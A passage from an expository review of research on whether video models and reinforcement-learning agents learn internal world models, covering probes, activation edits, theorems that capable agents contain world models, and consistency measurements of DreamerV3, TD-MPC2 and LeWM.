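The generator looks best with linear probes but worst with attentive probes, and the IntPhys 2 scores are imprecise because the final test used only 51 sets of videos. There seems to be no simple answer to which kind of training leads a network to encode more physics. The large gains from attentive probes are also hard to interpret, because the probe itself may compute the motion from a series of positions.

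Esmati and colleagues' linear probes make this less likely, but the compressed video is not a sufficient control. Measuring how much of the 81% comes from training would require a comparison with an untrained network, as with the orbit transformers. Esmati and colleagues also decoded the starting position and speed of a thrown ball, mostly with an R² of 0.99 or more. But in a simple video with one ball, both may be easy to read from the frames themselves, like the bright pixel in the first section.

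### Damaging and steering the activations

Esmati and colleagues also added noise to one layer at a time during generation, then used their probes to measure how implausible the resulting video was. In WAN, noise had the largest effect in the early layers, whereas the probes detected plausibility best in a much later one. The early layers therefore matter for the video, but damage to almost any part of the model could make a video look wrong. The implausibility scores also come from the same probes whose meaning is in question. The researchers describe their evidence as mainly correlational.

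Joseph and colleagues intervened more selectively on the encoders V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAEv2. About a third of the way through the encoders, where plausibility first becomes decodable, some attention heads (the units that move information between parts of the video) focus on nearby places and moments. They blocked this local attention in various ways and reran three probes: one for a ball's direction of motion, one for plausibility on IntPhys and one for recognising objects in still photographs.

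| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | Plausibility (% correct) | Photographs (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3 | 33.7 |
| Nearby places | 0.93 | 62.2 | 33.5 |
| Nearby moments | 0.83 | 51.9 | 30.3 |
| Both, over a shorter range | 0.14 | 61.7 | 33.1 |

The photographs column shows that the intervention did not impair the network in general. In the other two columns, blocking nearby moments reduced plausibility judgments almost to chance but left direction fairly easy to read, while the combined intervention did more damage to direction. Judging plausibility therefore doesn't seem to depend on the direction that the probe reads. The two sets of probe weights also overlapped no more than random ones would.

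Joseph and colleagues take this as evidence against a physics engine in the network, because an engine would reuse the same variables for both tasks. They also found that steering the represented direction required changing dozens of dimensions at once, whereas an engine would need only a few numbers. The second finding is stronger evidence than the first, because even a physics engine could store a ball's direction separately from a signal that something impossible had happened. Many of the impossible events in IntPhys, such as a cube turning into a cone, also don't involve direction.

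Both interventions also leave open whether V-JEPA 2 uses these representations to predict. The researchers studied only its encoder, and they measured the effect of steering by the direction that probes decoded afterwards. They did not check whether steering changed the predictor's forecast of where the ball would go.

### Unused knowledge or the probe's own work

A generator can produce impossible videos even when physical information can be decoded from its activations. Its later layers may not use that information, as with the object counts that had no effect on an image network's answer. Compression may distort a correct bounce. Judging a finished video is also easier than making one. The probes read activations for videos in which the ball has already vanished or reappeared, whereas a generator that starts from noise has to determine where the ball goes.

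A model's activations can also encode the current state accurately while its rule for predicting the next state is wrong. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show this with a model that predicts how actions affect a simulated pole balanced on a cart. They gave the model the exact state but added errors to its predictions of the next state. Probes still recovered the current state perfectly, but predictions many steps ahead became inaccurate.

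Researchers could first run a probe on a network with random weights and on kinds of violation absent from the probe's training data, to find out whether it reads a signal the network has computed or computes that signal itself. For example, a probe trained only on vanishing objects should also detect objects passing through walls if it reads a general signal of impossibility. If it fails, it may still have found a real but narrower signal.

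Editing the activations would then show whether the network uses the information the probe reads. In the first section's example, a ball moves at 1 metre per second behind a screen 2 metres wide. A researcher could change V-JEPA 2's activations so that a probe reads 2 metres per second, then pass them to the predictor. If the predictor uses the speed, its surprise should fall for a video in which the ball comes out after one second, which is too early at the original speed, and rise for one in which it comes out after two. In a video generator, the same edit at every denoising step should produce a video in which the ball comes out after one second. The researcher should check this by tracking the ball, as Fu and colleagues did, instead of using the probe again.

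If the edit has no effect, even when it covers several layers and many dimensions, the knowledge is probably unused. A further experiment could test whether it is *usable* by shifting the generator's activations towards those the probe classifies as "possible" while the generator makes a video. If balls then bounce at the right time more often than after random shifts of the same size, the generator had useful information that it was not using. *GEOPHYS* (2026) includes a different method in its comparisons, in which a generator makes up to 16 videos and V-JEPA 2's prediction error is used to choose which to keep, so any improvement could come entirely from what V-JEPA 2 has learned.

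## Agents that act: a proof that they contain a model, and measurements of the models they learn

Behavioural tests can go further with agents than with video models, which only watch, because an agent also acts, and researchers can give it new goals and see what it does. But Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) gives a philosophical reason to think that no such test can settle how a system works. Block imagined a machine that holds typed conversations of limited length. Its programmers have stored every sensible conversation that fits within the limit. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and types the next line. Block thought this machine no more intelligent than a toaster, even though it would pass any test within the limit.

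An agent could work the same way, with a table that lists an action for every goal and every history. A table covering just 20 remarks of conversation, each chosen from 100 options, would have to cover 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible conversations. This size is a good reason to think that no real network is a complete lookup table. But Block's argument requires only that such a machine be possible, and many compact mechanisms are neither tables nor simulators, such as the local rules in the Othello network.

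Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent, whatever its design, must have learned a model of its environment if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. This theorem seems to contradict Block.

### What the theorem assumes

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, and does not change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other, has at least two actions, and never chooses at random. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of these transition probabilities, P(s′|s, a), where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. Their definition covers how states change, which Li and colleagues left out of theirs.

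A goal consists of sub-goals that the agent must achieve in order, either immediately, at the next step or eventually. It can also offer alternatives, such as "fix the machine, or find an engineer and report the fault". The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent must satisfy a regret bound:

P(success | agent) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(success | best possible agent)

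If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time. From the agent's choices alone, one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Longer goals can make up for an agent's poor performance. Estimating a transition probability of 0.5 to within 0.05 requires goals of depth 201 if the agent is perfect (δ = 0), and depth 2,001 if it succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible agent (δ = 0.9). However, an agent can satisfy the bound without having learned about rare transitions, because estimating a probability of 0.001 as 0 gives an absolute error of only 0.001.

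### Working out a probability from choices

Suppose a robot's push opens a stiff door with probability 0.7, and the robot can always close the door and try again. A researcher who can't look inside the robot gives it this goal: either press a red button and then open the door on at most k of the next ten pushes, or press a blue button and then open it on more than k. The robot must press a button before pushing, so its first action shows which alternative it is pursuing.

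| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Blue |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Blue |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Red |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Red |

The researcher repeats the question with larger and larger k until the robot presses red. With ten pushes, a perfect robot switches at k = 7. The procedure subtracts a half from this k and divides by the number of pushes, which gives an estimate of (7 − 0.5)/10 = 0.65. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. A robot with δ = 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8 with ten pushes, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75. To recover the whole model, the researcher does the same for every combination of state, action and next state.

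*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) showed that simpler goals are enough. A researcher could ask the robot to choose between opening the door on several pushes in a row and failing on one push. The probability of one failure is 0.3. The probability of three openings in a row is 0.343, so the robot should choose the openings. For four in a row it is 0.24, so the robot should choose the failure. From these two choices alone, the researcher can infer that each push opens the door with a probability between 0.68 and 0.73. Cifuentes also extended the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random, provided that δ is below 0.5.

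The theorem does not cover agents whose goals concern only the next state. Suppose the robot can push the door or kick it, and its only goal is to have the door open one step later. It should push whether pushing works 70% of the time and kicking 40%, or pushing works 2% of the time and kicking 1%. Its choice shows that pushing works at least as often as kicking, but puts no limits on either probability. Richens and colleagues proved that this holds even for an agent that chooses perfectly for every possible set of target states. Longer goals reveal more because the agent must compare the outcomes of repeated attempts, and the result of that comparison depends on the probabilities themselves.

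### Whether the model is inside the agent

The theorem is compatible with Block's argument, because it applies to lookup tables too. Suppose the robot contains only a list of buttons, blue for k = 1 to 6 and red for k = 7 to 10, and instructions for pushing and closing the door. The researcher would still recover the estimate of 0.65, although no entry in the list is a probability and the robot never calculates one. The theorem shows that a capable agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct the model, but not that the agent has done the reconstruction.

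Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with depth, so a table covering every goal up to a given depth would be impossibly large. But the proof uses only a small set of these goals. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 possible transitions. With 100 goals for each transition, a table of 200,000 first actions, plus directions for getting from state to state, would cover the goals the proof uses. A network that handles far more goals than it could store answers for probably contains something more compact than a table, but this is an argument from size and not part of the theorem.

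Richens and colleagues say they have proved that the agent's policy (the rule that turns histories and goals into actions) encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan. They also write that a capable network's activations must encode the model, because the activations determine the policy. This is true only in a weak sense. The procedure combines the agent's answers to many separate questions, so the activations on any single occasion need not contain a probability that a probe could read.

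They also object that editing activations to establish a world model risks circular reasoning. They argue that expecting an agent to adapt correctly to such edits assumes that it already has a causal model. This seems wrong as a criticism of the experiments described earlier, because the researchers tested their prediction that the network would respond correctly, and in several networks the edits did not have the predicted effect.

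Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error fell from 0.171, for agents with 500 steps of experience and goals of depth 10, to 0.031, for agents with 10,000 steps and goals of depth 200 or more. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model that is already there. This is much less surprising than finding a model in an agent built without an explicit one. For agents with only 500 steps of experience, even goals of depth 600 reduced the error only to 0.155. The remaining error presumably came from the agents' own models, since 500 steps give only about five observations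 of each action in each state.

The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state, so it does not cover latent causes. Cifuentes extended it to agents that see only part of the state, or even nothing useful. Cifuentes calls this result counterintuitive, but it is possible because the goals still refer to the hidden states. After its first action, an agent can pursue the goals in the proof by moving at random until it has made the required attempts by chance, and it may never find out whether it succeeded. Only the first choice requires knowledge of the hidden probabilities. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without that knowledge. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect an agent to discover latent causes that do not affect its observations. Prediction cannot identify such causes either.

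### Robustness to change

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a related theorem about interventions on the process that generates an agent's data, including interventions on its latent variables. The theorem states that an agent that satisfies a regret bound under a large enough set of these interventions must have learned an approximate causal model of the process. For a perfect agent, the model is exact.

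The barometer from an earlier section shows why adapting to changes requires knowledge of causes. A low reading there raises the probability of a storm from 0.26 to 0.65. Suppose an agent takes an umbrella whenever a storm is more likely than not, and learns that a prankster forces the needle down on a randomly chosen fraction q of days. The probability of a storm after a low reading is now

(0.17(1 − q) + 0.26q) / (0.26(1 − q) + q)

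where 0.17 is the probability that a normal day has both a low reading and a storm. This falls to 0.5 when q is one in seven, so the agent should ignore low readings if the prankster is any busier than that. An agent that believed low readings caused storms would go on taking its umbrella. By varying q, a researcher could find out from the agent's choices both which way it takes the causation to run and how strong it takes the connection to be.

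Richens and colleagues point out that achieving many goals in an unchanging environment requires less causal knowledge than this. If the air pressure and the barometer reading change within the same time step, an agent can plan using the probability of each combination, without knowing which affects the other. The agent still learns the effects of its own actions. As with the later theorem, recovering a causal model from an agent's choices does not show that the agent represents one, and real agents adapt to only some changes.

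### Measuring the part that predicts

Some agents have a component designed as a world model, which researchers can test directly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three such designs in October 2026. DreamerV3 learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. TD-MPC2 also learns from rewards but does not reconstruct anything. LeWM learns only to predict its own next internal state, without rewards, and the researchers added a planner afterwards. The agents performed simple simulated tasks: swinging a pendulum upright and balancing it, doing the same with a pole by moving the cart it stands on (CartPole), and touching a target with a two-jointed arm (Reacher). Each agent received either the exact physical state or images.

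All three designs have an encoder, which turns observations into an internal state z, and a dynamics model f̂, which predicts the next internal state from the current one and an action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call such a world model *faithful* if, once the encoder has seen enough observations, it meets two conditions:

1. f̂(zₜ, aₜ) = zₜ₊₁. Predicting the next internal state gives the same result as letting the action happen and encoding what follows.
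2. If two internal states are the same, the physical states are the same too.

The first condition alone would be too easy to meet, because an encoder that always gave the same z would make prediction trivial.

To test the first condition, the researchers encoded the start of a recorded episode, then applied the dynamics model H times using the recorded actions, with no further observations. They compared the resulting state ẑ with the state z that the encoder gave for what really happened:

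LRC(H) = R²(z, ẑ)

LRC stands for latent rollout consistency, and a perfect score is 1. The researchers tested the second condition with non-linear probes for positions and speeds.

Some agents earned high reward but had low consistency, and others showed the reverse. The table gives results for CartPole, where the highest possible reward is about 1,000. The agents in the last two rows received a single image and the true speeds of the cart and pole.

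| Agent and input | LRC, 10 steps | LRC, 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, exact state | 0.95 | 0.82 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, exact state | 0.97 | 0.83 | 878 |
| LeWM, exact state | 1.00 | 1.00 | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, image and speeds | 0.80 | 0.05 | 865 |
| LeWM, image and speeds | 0.99 | 0.94 | 195 |

TD-MPC2 did almost as well with a model whose predictions were nearly useless after 30 steps as it did with a good model. Thirty steps is less than a second of simulated time, which is too short to swing the pole up. LeWM did not solve the task, even though its model was much more consistent.

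TD-MPC2 can succeed with a poor model because it plans only three steps ahead and uses a separate part of the network, the value function, to estimate the reward after that. To find out how much the agent relied on such parts, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider removed the components that predict reward, estimate value and choose actions, then planned with the dynamics model alone. Agents trained on exact states still scored about 900 on the pendulum and CartPole, but only when planning at least 20 to 50 steps ahead. Agents trained on images reached only about 550 on the pendulum and 400 on CartPole. Both kinds did well on Reacher, but planning a single step ahead was enough there, so success on that task is weak evidence that the model is good.

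This is fairly strong evidence that the other components were compensating for poor dynamics. One weakness is that the new planner used a probe to convert each predicted internal state into physical terms, and the probe may have failed on unusual states. But the same method worked for the agents trained on exact states.

Learning from images is harder partly because a single image shows where a pole is but not how fast it is moving, so the encoder has to work out speeds from several images. Compared with a control probe trained on shuffled labels, the error in reading positions was 0% to 7% for most agents, while the error for speeds was 3% to 22% and consistently higher for agents trained on images. Supplying the true speeds raised TD-MPC2's ten-step consistency on CartPole from 0.30 to 0.81. It did not help DreamerV3, perhaps because the speeds reached the part that interprets observations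 but not the part that predicts.

LeWM can also fail when no information is missing. In another experiment, the researchers gave it the complete CartPole state, scrambled by a fixed, reversible function. LeWM could no longer solve the task when the function had two or three layers.

Low consistency does not always mean that the dynamics model is wrong. When Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used the exact simulator as the model but added small errors to the encoding, the errors grew with each step and consistency collapsed, though reward could stay high. The main tests also used random actions, and an agent might need an accurate model only in the situations it normally encounters, so they repeated the tests on each agent's own behaviour. Consistency was the same or lower, except for LeWM with images on Reacher.

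They also examined a single large TD-MPC2 network trained on 30 tasks with exact states. Across the tasks, the correlation between reward and 30-step consistency was −0.11, which is not statistically different from zero. With only 30 tasks, the true value could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3. The tasks also differ greatly in how easy they are to predict, so improving the model could still help on any one of them. More strikingly, the network got nearly the maximum reward on most of the tasks with a walking figure while its consistency was close to zero.

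A model can also predict accurately without representing what an action directly affects. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) simulated four objects that influence one another in a ring, plus three irrelevant variables that tended to change along with the action during training. The model with the lowest prediction error had no representation of which object the action affected first. Another model had to pick a single variable as the one the action directly affected, and it picked an irrelevant one in every test case. The researchers then ran the simulator twice from the same state, with and without the action, and trained the model on which variable changed first. After this training, it picked the right object 99.95% of the time. A consistency score based on recorded actions might not reveal this error.

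### Whether the theorem and the measurements conflict

TD-MPC2 was capable even though its model was poor. For two reasons, this does not contradict the theorem, which implies that capable agents must have accurate models.

The first is that the theorem requires success at many compound goals, while most of these agents had only one. An agent that only has to balance a pole can ignore everything about the pole that doesn't affect balancing it. Even the network trained on 30 tasks controlled 11 different bodies, so it had fewer than three tasks per body on average. The original theorem also doesn't cover continuous states, which these tasks have, or agents that see only images, as some of these did.

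Second, the theorem concerns the whole agent, whereas LRC measures only the part its designers labelled the model. Information about how the world changes could be in the value function instead. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) showed how to extract it from agents that have no explicit model but learn Q-values, which are estimates of how much future reward will follow from each action in each state. These estimates have to be consistent with one another, because the value of an action depends on the value of the state it leads to. Their method, P-learning, searches for the transition probabilities that make the agent's estimates as consistent as possible.

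A maze example shows why several goals help. Suppose each step away from a goal multiplies a square's value by 0.9. If the agent's estimates for reaching the exit imply that moving left leads to a square worth 0.81, that square must be two steps from the exit. Squares X and Y are both two steps away, so these estimates can't distinguish them. For a second goal, X is one step away and worth 0.9, while Y is three steps away and worth 0.73. If the agent's estimates for that goal imply a value of 0.9, moving left leads to X.

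In grid worlds with four rooms, Letcher and colleagues recovered almost perfect models using one goal when moves were predictable, four when wind disturbed them and 20 when the agent could be teleported. In Reacher, four goals were enough, and the recovered model was accurate about speed even though all four goals concerned position. New policies trained entirely inside this model were nearly optimal at reaching chosen speeds, which the original agent had never learned to do.

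This makes it plausible that an agent's value function contains information about dynamics that its dynamics model lacks, a possibility Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider mention. Applying P-learning to the value function of a TD-MPC2 agent trained on images would test this. If the recovered model predicted CartPole better than the agent's own dynamics model, the agent would hold the missing information in its value function. If not, the agent probably succeeds without an accurate model of the whole task. But P-learning has the same limitation as the procedure for the robot and the door. The researchers turn the values into a model, and the original Reacher agent could not use that model to pursue speeds.

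### Following an edit through time

To test whether a network uses its internal state to simulate, researchers can edit the state once and let the network run. The Othello edits tested only the next move and had to be repeated in several layers. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, edited a recurrent network's state once and followed its predictions for 12 steps, without showing it new observations or correcting its state.

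Their network has 192 activations and predicts the motion of two discs that can collide. Suppose one disc moves at 1 unit per step towards an identical disc at rest 10 units away. They collide after 10 steps, and the second disc has moved 2 units by step 12. If an edit doubles the first disc's represented speed, the collision should come after 5 steps, and the second disc should have moved 14 units by step 12. To produce this sequence, the changed speed has to alter the later positions, which determine when the discs collide and how they move afterwards. An edit that only shifted the network's next output could not produce it.

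Liu and Chen used a simple formula to calculate each edit from the current state and the requested change of speed, without using the activations the network would have had if the disc had been moving faster. Changing the activations along only four directions was enough to produce the right trajectory, by criteria the researchers had fixed in advance. The method passed their replication test, which required success in at least two of three newly trained networks. It also worked when they changed a disc's horizontal and vertical speeds together, although they had fitted the formula only to changes in one at a time.

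The network received the positions and speeds as noisy numbers, so it did not have to extract them from images. Its training also included trajectories in which a disc's speed suddenly changed, which probably made the network easier to edit. Edits to position failed the controls for specificity, so the method does not give general control over the represented scene. Despite these limits, the result is more direct evidence of simulation than decoding a hidden ball's position at every moment, because the network had to compute the later consequences of one change by itself.

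A follow-up, *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026), tracked the edit inside the network. After one step, only 0.8% to 13.7% of its effect on the activations (measured by squared size) still lay along the original four directions. Chen and Liu calculated how the network's own dynamics would carry those directions forward, and the new directions captured 87% to 97% of the effect after one step and 88% to 98% after 12. When they restarted the network using only the change that this calculation predicted, that change kept much of the edit's influence on later motion.

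Some movement of this kind is expected, because a change in speed becomes a change in position. A disc that moves 1 unit per step faster is 10 units further along after ten steps. But the movement could mislead researchers who use other structural tests. If they looked for the edit only along its original directions, they would wrongly conclude that the network had discarded it.

A researcher could apply the same test to an agent, where the edit should change its actions as well as its predictions. In CartPole, the edit could increase the represented speed of a pole swinging upwards. An agent that relies on its dynamics model should then start braking the pole earlier. If its predictions changed but its actions did not, the model could simulate the pole but would not be controlling the cart.
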